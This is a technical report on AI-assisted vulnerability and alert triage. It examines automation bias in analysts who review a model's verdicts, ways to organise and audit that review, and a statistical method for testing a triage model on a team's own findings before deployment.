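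| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong with the agent | Analysts wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Right | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are clearly larger than chance. The agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts saved analysts from many false alarms, but its incorrect ones nearly tripled the share of attacks that analysts missed. The order of the queue may explain part of the gap, because analysts with the agent reached the supposedly harmless emails last.

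The analysts caught 54% of the planted attacks that the agent had called harmless. If the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails, as the experiment assumed, analysts would confirm about 70 of those. They would also catch about 11 of the other 20 if they read the emails that the agent had cleared. Bono nevertheless concludes that people need not check the "not malicious" verdicts, since they mostly agree with them. Microsoft sells the agent, and its product already closes those emails without review.

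Those 11 take a lot of analyst time. An analyst who reads 20 cleared emails has a 54% chance of catching the one mistake among them. At roughly two minutes an email, that is a little over an hour per attack caught. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) An hour may be too long to spend on one phishing email, but it is little time to spend on a vulnerability that attackers could use to enter a hospital's network.

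*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study with similar results, followed six experienced analysts in a university's security operations centre, the team that investigates signs of an attack. A model investigated alerts and drafted reports, and the analysts decided what to file. Across 108 cases, they changed 36 of the model's verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious. They accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. In 34 cases they deleted its recommended action, and they never added one.

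Nobody independently rechecked the 38 benign verdicts, so all of them may have been correct. The analysts had good reasons for many of the downgrades. Fifteen alerts concerned a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious in general but is ordinary where students run their own devices. Still, reviewers who nearly always downgrade cases protect well against over-rating but poorly against under-rating.

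### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors, acting on wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In triage, an analyst makes the first error by approving a CVSS score that is too low, and the second by never opening a finding that the model left at the bottom of the queue. Experiments mostly measure the first error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

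A fluent rationale can make the bias worse because a model can write one just as easily for a wrong answer. Suppose the model rates the document server as needing an account and explains that the program checks the user's login before sending a file. A reviewer who only asks whether the explanation makes sense will approve the rating, even if reading the code would show that the check covers a different page. In the earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, the fixed format of the explanations sometimes led the model to describe false alarms as real vulnerabilities.

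People are more likely to follow a model's advice when it sounds confident. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people who were not security analysts looked for phishing emails or network intrusions, with a model's help either from the start or later. In the phishing task, the odds that they followed the model's advice were nearly five times as high when it sounded definite. The help was useful overall. Across both tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases and gave up a right answer after bad advice in eight. In another 14 cases, they ignored good advice and stayed wrong. The study used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now old, and a newer, more accurate model would change these numbers.

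The form of the explanation also seems to matter. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were fastest with a short written rationale, averaging 16.7 seconds per alert with 71% accuracy. However, less experienced participants sometimes accepted the rationale uncritically. With an explanation of what would change the verdict, they took 21.2 seconds and were 78% accurate. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence bar and an optional rationale, and lowest, at 65%, with the bar alone. Each person saw only four alerts of each kind, so the ranking is tentative. Rajhans also does not report separate results for cases where the advice was wrong.

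Studies outside security find the same mixture of benefit and harm:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They did better with the AI, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement.
- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%.
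- In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading an AI's analysis raised accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. In 58.9% of the cases that the researchers coded, people had deferred to the AI as an authority.

The 7% is much lower than Microsoft's 46% partly because it also covers the many cases where the advice was good. Adding an expert also doesn't guarantee a better result than the model would reach alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors managed patients better with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer and did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone.

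### What a full queue does to review

The more accurate a model is, the less often a reviewer who checks its work will find a mistake. If 9% of closures are wrong, as in the rough estimate from Elastic's sample, someone who reads 50 a day will see four or five mistakes. If 1% are wrong, the same person will see one every two days. Microsoft had told its analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right. The analysts' checking failed on the "not malicious" verdicts, which they had more reason to trust. They showed no clear sign of accepting the "malicious" verdicts uncritically, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts without the agent.

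Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a time limit for half the images. The experts did not abandon correct judgements after wrong advice more often under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger.

In a survey of 214 experts by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery, close to half admitted that, for lack of time, they close or postpone findings they have not fully verified (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*). Among the teams that do this, 57% said that at least three quarters of the findings they do check are real. Teams may pick the most plausible findings to check, so a smaller share of the unchecked ones may be real. A vendor gains from showing that teams can't cope, but the result is easier to believe because the respondents were admitting to something unflattering.

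Most of the large companies in the survey had over 1,000 findings waiting for triage, and about a quarter had over 10,000. At half an hour each, 10,000 findings would take one person about two and a half years. If a company with that backlog requires a human to approve every closure, reviewers will probably click to approve without checking the findings. More than half of the security leaders admitted to the practice, compared with about a third of the people doing the triage. Zorz adds that half of all respondents think hiring more people would not solve the problem.

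Review can be worth its cost even if it misses many mistakes. In the earlier break-even example, the reviewer was assumed to catch 80% of wrong decisions, and review paid for itself if more than one closure in 1,600 was wrong. If the reviewer catches only a third, as in the less favourable reading of Pan and colleagues' test, the threshold rises to about one in 670. Elastic's estimated error rate is still far above that. But if 9% of closures are wrong and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, more than 4% will still be wrong after review, so organising the review to catch more is worthwhile.

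### Ways to organise the review

Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence from other fields that this reduces over-reliance. It does not eliminate it, since the pathologists had judged every image alone two weeks earlier and still gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. The method also uses up most of the time the model was meant to save. A quicker version would be for reviewers to first answer only the question the decision depends on, such as whether an attacker needs an account.

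Showing evidence saves more time, provided the reviewer can check it quickly. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, and can increase it otherwise. In the university's operations centre, analysts hardly used the model while it reported its database lookups in words. Once the software attached screenshots of the lookups, which the text-only model could not have invented, use rose from 1.4% of cases in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The increase shows that analysts wanted evidence they could check, although wider use does not mean they caught more errors.

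Evidence can be genuine and still not support the conclusion. In one case at the centre, an alert cited a known piece of malware as background information. The model looked up the malware and reported it as if it were on the university's computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have been authentic. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern when the practitioners rated the evidence behind the model's wrong answers as factual but less relevant. A reviewer therefore has to check both that the evidence is true and that it supports the rating. None of these studies tested showing the evidence while hiding the verdict, which would be the more direct way to prevent bias.

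When someone has to reproduce a flaw, they test the claim that it exists instead of only judging the argument for it. Ullah and colleagues report that models scored lower when studies, mainly of automatic repair, ran a real exploit instead of comparing text. But failing to reproduce a flaw is still a weak reason to close a finding, and even a successful reproduction doesn't answer most of the question of how severe the flaw is.

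A second reviewer makes most sense for downgrades and closures. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows why in a simulation, so its numbers depend on its assumptions. The simulated system detects 98.4% of attacks. Compared with minimal review, having analysts review every alert cuts the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%. But it also cuts the share of attacks that lead to action from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts dismiss 10% of the real attacks they review. If a second analyst had to agree before anyone dismissed an alert, and the two made independent mistakes, 97.4% of attacks would lead to action under the same assumptions, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. The benefit shrinks if the second analyst sees the first one's reasons and simply agrees.

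Random audits of closed findings cost less than reading every closure. If 1% of closures are wrong, the chance that a random sample contains at least one error is:

- 100 closures: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%
- 300 closures: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 300 closures, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of all closures are wrong. The same result from a sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%. At half an hour each, reviewing 300 closures takes 150 hours. A team that wants the same assurance that the rate is below 0.1% needs a sample of about 3,000, which would take about 1,500 hours.

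These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors catch only 54% of errors, as Microsoft's analysts did, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 80%. Auditors should therefore not see the model's verdict or its reasons. Mixing some open findings into the sample would also keep them from assuming that everything in it was closed.

An audit also estimates how many closures are wrong but finds only the errors in its sample. If a team has closed 10,000 findings and 1% of the closures are wrong, it has missed 100 real flaws, and a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. When an audit finds an error, the team has to look for others like it, for example by reopening every closure based on the same mistaken belief about a product. Sampling more heavily also makes sense where a missed flaw would do serious harm.

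### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the model. They can approve its answer with one click, but to overrule it they have to open the code, run a test or ask the team that owns the server. If a manager sets a quota based on how fast people approve, reviewers can meet it only by approving.

Reviewers also need to know things about the organisation that the model doesn't. The analysts at the university could clear the tunnel alerts because they knew what students do on its network. An outside contractor looking at the same alerts could have added little to the model's report.

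Human review also depends on the reviewer's authority to reject the model's output. Reviewers who have to justify every disagreement to a manager, but never an approval, have a strong reason to approve. In interviews, 20 of Johnson and colleagues' 24 participants wanted the developer to keep the final judgement, and some pointed out that they would have to answer for the code. The university's analysts could reject anything the model wrote, and they used it at their own risk because management had not officially approved it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* suggests that this encouraged caution, but leaves open whether the analysts would stay as cautious if management approved the model.

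Finally, the team should record each override, its direction and what happened to the finding afterwards. An approval rate of 98% could mean that the model is very accurate or that reviewers are approving its decisions without checking them. To find out which, a team can plant a few wrong closures in the queue, as Microsoft did, and reopen any that reviewers miss. The share that reviewers catch is the catch rate in the break-even rule, measured on the team's own staff and findings.

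## How should a team test a triage model before relying on it?

A team should test a triage model on its own recent findings, run each one several times with production settings, and look mainly at the urgent findings the model misses. Urgent findings are rare, so a team with 1,000 past findings can learn a lot about false alarms but much less about misses. In the example below, a model that misses one urgent finding in ten could still get a perfect result.

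There seems to be no official standard for testing triage models, only guidance on testing AI in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that is partly for organisations deploying AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a second draft, which gives a four-stage method for designing one's own tests. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to decide a test's purpose first, imitate real use and consider whether the model has already seen the answers. Steps below that cite no source are suggestions for applying this advice to triage, not established practice.

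### Choosing the cases

Suppose a company has 1,000 findings from the past two years, 50 of them urgent, meaning that the right action was Attend or Act. It wants a model to pick out the urgent ones among new findings. It first sorts the old findings by the date each flaw became public. In 400 of them (20 urgent), the flaw became public before the end of the model's training data, and in the other 600 (30 urgent), it became public later.

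The model's training data may include the older flaws' official scores, patches and news of attacks. The model could then repeat the right answer without working it out from the report, but it can't do this for a new flaw. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found signs of this in Linux kernel repairs, where AI agents more often wrote patches almost identical to the developers' own if the bug dated from before the model's training cutoff.

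Similar scores on old and new cases don't prove that a model has memorised nothing, since the new cases may be easier. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in scores after the cutoff on maths and physics questions, and the older models that Al Haddad and colleagues tested did slightly better on newer flaws. It is safer to leave the old cases out of the test.

The company can still use the 400 older findings to write its prompt, rules and worked examples. Ullah and colleagues recommend using earlier records for development and later ones for testing. A random split can put reports of the same flaw in both the development and test sets. Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) warn that random splits make models look better at detecting vulnerabilities than they are in practice.

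A model's training cutoff can be hard to establish. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Anthropic's stated date, January 2025, the model's own answer, April 2024, and test results that point to February 2023 and December 2024. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that Anthropic gives one date for the end of the training data and another for reliable knowledge, while DeepSeek's technical reports give neither. The team should use the latest date it can find, or the model's release date if it finds none.

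Testing on recent flaws doesn't help if the model can look up the answer. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) follows a flaw whose EPSS score was 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 by day 30. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same period, and CISA added it to KEV about two months later. A model tested today with live data would see the later scores and the KEV entry, which no analyst had in the first week. The team should give the model only what was available on the day of the original decision, using archived EPSS scores and saved copies of web pages. In *ThreatLens*, Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (2026) also removed CVE numbers and exact dates from the text to make it harder for their models to recognise a flaw.

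### Why urgent cases set the size of the test

The company tests the model on all 30 recent urgent findings and a random 270 of the other 570. If a model misses 10% of urgent findings, the chance that it misses none of 30 is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. A perfect score on the 30 urgent cases therefore rules out miss rates above about 10% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, after no misses in n urgent cases, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

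| Urgent cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be | Recent findings needed if 5% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 600 |
| 60 | about 5% | 1,200 |
| 300 | about 1% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 60,000 |

These figures assume the model misses no urgent cases. If it misses one, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 475 urgent cases instead of 300. Routine findings don't count toward that total. Running the same 30 cases ten times each is no substitute for 300 different cases, because a model that misreads a report once will often misread it again.

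A stricter definition of "urgent" makes the shortage worse. Of 38,368 CVEs published in 2025, Martinuz and Ceravolo found that CISA added 40, or about one in 1,000, to KEV between one and seven months after publication. A company that counted only such flaws as urgent might have just one in its whole history. It could get more by pooling cases with similar organisations or having analysts write realistic ones, though invented cases may be easier than real ones.

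### Labels and runs

Two analysts then label the 300 cases independently, using the same saved evidence and without seeing the model's answers. They record each SSVC decision point as well as the action. The company can't reuse its original decisions, because some may have been wrong. A third analyst settles disputes, and the company records how often the first two disagreed, since their disagreement limits how accurate any model can appear.

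Wrong labels also distort measures of reliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark with errors in its answer key. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every AI agent looked better at predicting its own failures.

The company runs each case five times, as the Princeton researchers do, with the same model version, prompt, tools and settings as in production. It spreads the runs over several days, because server load can change answers. If production will use a majority vote of three runs, each of the five tests should be a complete three-run vote.

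The 1,500 runs cost between $750 and $1,725 at the $0.50 to $1.15 that Elastic pays to analyse a report without reproducing it. Labelling costs more, because it takes 300 hours of analysts' time if each analyst spends half an hour on a case.

### Reading the results

Suppose the test produces the following results. The first, third and fifth rows include only the first run of each case, because the model will run once per finding in production.

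| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 2 of 30 (7%) | 2% to 21% |
| Urgent cases missed in at least one of five runs | 5 of 30 (17%) | 7% to 34% |
| Needless escalations | 27 of 270 (10%) | 7% to 14% |
| Cases that flip across the action threshold | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7% to 14% |
| Wrong actions that were too high | 45 of 60 (75%) | 63% to 84% |

These are Wilson intervals, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends for yes-or-no results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the textbook margin of error fails on small samples. If a model missed none of 30 cases, the textbook formula would give a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never misses anything.

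In the first run, the model put 271 of the 300 cases on the right side of the threshold, an accuracy of 90%. The Princeton researchers say an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The same conclusion follows here from the model's true miss rate, which could be anywhere from one urgent finding in 50 to one in five.

The test also makes the model's escalations look more reliable than they would be in production, because urgent cases are twice as common in the sample as in the 600 recent findings. In the sample, 28 of 55 escalations were right, or 51%. Among all 600, the same error rates would give 28 correct escalations and 57 needless ones, so only 33% would be right. The company should use the 33% figure to plan staffing. The mix of cases also affects whether the model's errors are mostly needless escalations or missed urgent cases.

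The company can now check whether it could stop reviewing the findings that the model would close. In the earlier break-even example, with a $100,000 loss from each wrong closure, review was worthwhile if more than one closure in 1,600 was wrong. If the model closes everything it doesn't escalate, it would correctly close about 513 of the 600 findings. The break-even point is then 513/1,600, or 0.32 missed urgent findings, which is 1.1% of the 30 urgent findings. Showing a miss rate that low would take about 280 urgent cases without a miss, so this company should keep a person reviewing closures even if the model escalates all 30.

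### Comparing the model with simple rules

A model that does well may still be no better than a simple rule based on free data. For findings with a CVE, the company can put flaws already in KEV first and sort the rest by EPSS score, using data from the day of each decision. It then escalates as many findings as the model did and compares how many in each set were urgent. Reports of new flaws have no EPSS score or KEV entry, so they need another rule, such as escalating anything that anyone can reach from the internet without logging in.

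Suppose the rule catches 24 of the 30 urgent cases and the model catches 28. Both catch 23 of the same cases, the model alone catches five, and the rule alone catches one. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still happen about one time in five. The company would need more urgent cases to show that the model is better, although the five cases that only the model caught are worth reading.

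EPSS is usually a harder baseline to beat than CVSS, but not always. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected the top 5% of CVEs by each score and counted how many CISA later added to KEV. In the 2025 group, the EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 CVEs that CISA added, and the CVSS selection included five. In the early 2026 group, the EPSS selection included three of 11, and the CVSS selection included four.

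The CVSS results depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. In the 2025 group, they filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list with flaws that scored 9.8, choosing the ones published earliest. With other choices, the list would have caught between three and nine of the 40. Empirical Security found that language models' scores also tie often. In a fair comparison, the team sets the tie-breaking rule in advance and reports the best and worst results that other choices could have given.

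The version of the baseline also matters, because a model that beat an old version might not beat a new one. A new version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that its score on the developers' own measure rose from 0.514 to 0.633.

Any system can score better in a test than in real use if the test set has too large a share of exploited flaws. The best ranker in *ThreatLens*, a small model trained for the task, put 80% of the flaws that soon entered KEV in its weekly top 20, more than three times as many as EPSS. But *ThreatLens* sampled only 50 other flaws for each one that entered KEV. Martinuz and Ceravolo's data had nearly 1,000 for each, so a top-20 list drawn from a real week's flaws would probably catch a much smaller share.

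### Changing one fact at a time

The company should also edit some of its reports and check whether the model responds correctly. For the document server, the changes could include these:

| Change to the report | Correct effect on priority |
|---|---|
| Describe the same facts in other words | None |
| List the possible answers in reverse order | None |
| Add "this could destroy the company" | None |
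| Move the server from the internet to an isolated network | Lower |
| Require an administrator's account instead of no account | Lower |

The team needs to test both kinds of change because a model that answers "Attend" every time would pass the first three tests, and one that overreacts to every edit might pass the last two. Moving the server should lower its priority but not its CVSS base score.

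Some answers will change between runs even when the report stays the same. If two runs on the original reports disagree on 5% of cases, and adding the dramatic sentence changes 20%, the sentence probably caused most of those changes. It would be further evidence if most of the changes were to higher ratings, as expected from a dramatic sentence, since random changes should go both ways.

The Princeton researchers recommend rewording instructions, reordering fields and simulating technical faults. They found that agents often cope with a real fault, such as a time-out, but fail when somebody rephrases a request. For triage, a failed KEV lookup is a useful fault to simulate. The model should then answer "undetermined", not "no known exploitation".

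### Putting the model into use

A model that passes should first run alongside the existing process, without affecting how findings are handled. Analysts should record their own decisions before they see the model's. Elastic's 85% agreement figure comes from past reports, and the company writes that performance on new reports "is the number that matters".

This trial will reveal broken data feeds and unfamiliar kinds of report sooner than it will show how often the model misses urgent findings. The example company receives about ten findings a week, so only about six urgent ones would arrive in 12 weeks.

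For every decision, the company should log the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the evidence the model saw, its answer and what the analyst did. Without a record of the evidence, nobody can later tell whether an answer changed because of new facts or because the model gave a different answer to the same facts. The International Network likewise advises evaluators who adjust a test to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

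The company should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, rules or data sources. Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's results. In the study by Camarato and colleagues, CodeLlama, a small open model, caught 86.5% of the vulnerable code samples with one prompt and 27.9% with another. Its accuracy was similar with both, at 47.2% and 48.4%, because it also raised fewer false alarms with the second prompt. Elastic found that adding rules to its prompt made Claude give less weight to the existing ones, so a fix for one type of report can worsen results for another.

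The company also needs to test again when it switches to a better model. The Princeton researchers compared 14 models from early 2024 to late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. A newer model usually has a later training cutoff, so its training data may include some of the 300 cases, and the company will need new ones. It also needs new cases if it has adjusted the prompt to fix failures in the test, because the old cases no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar findings.

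Finally, the company should decide before launch which results will stop the automation. There seem to be no published limits for triage, so these are only suggestions:

- The model leaves a flaw that attackers are already using below the threshold.
- An urgent test case that the model caught in all five runs falls below the threshold when the company reruns it.
- The provider changes or retires the model version.
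- The model escalates 12 or more of a month's 40 findings.

Based on the test, the team should expect about six escalations in a month of 40 findings, and chance alone would produce 12 or more in fewer than one month in 100. A count that high could come from a fault in the model or a real wave of attacks, and a person has to find out which. The company therefore has to keep enough trained analysts to take over the queue on the day the automation stops.
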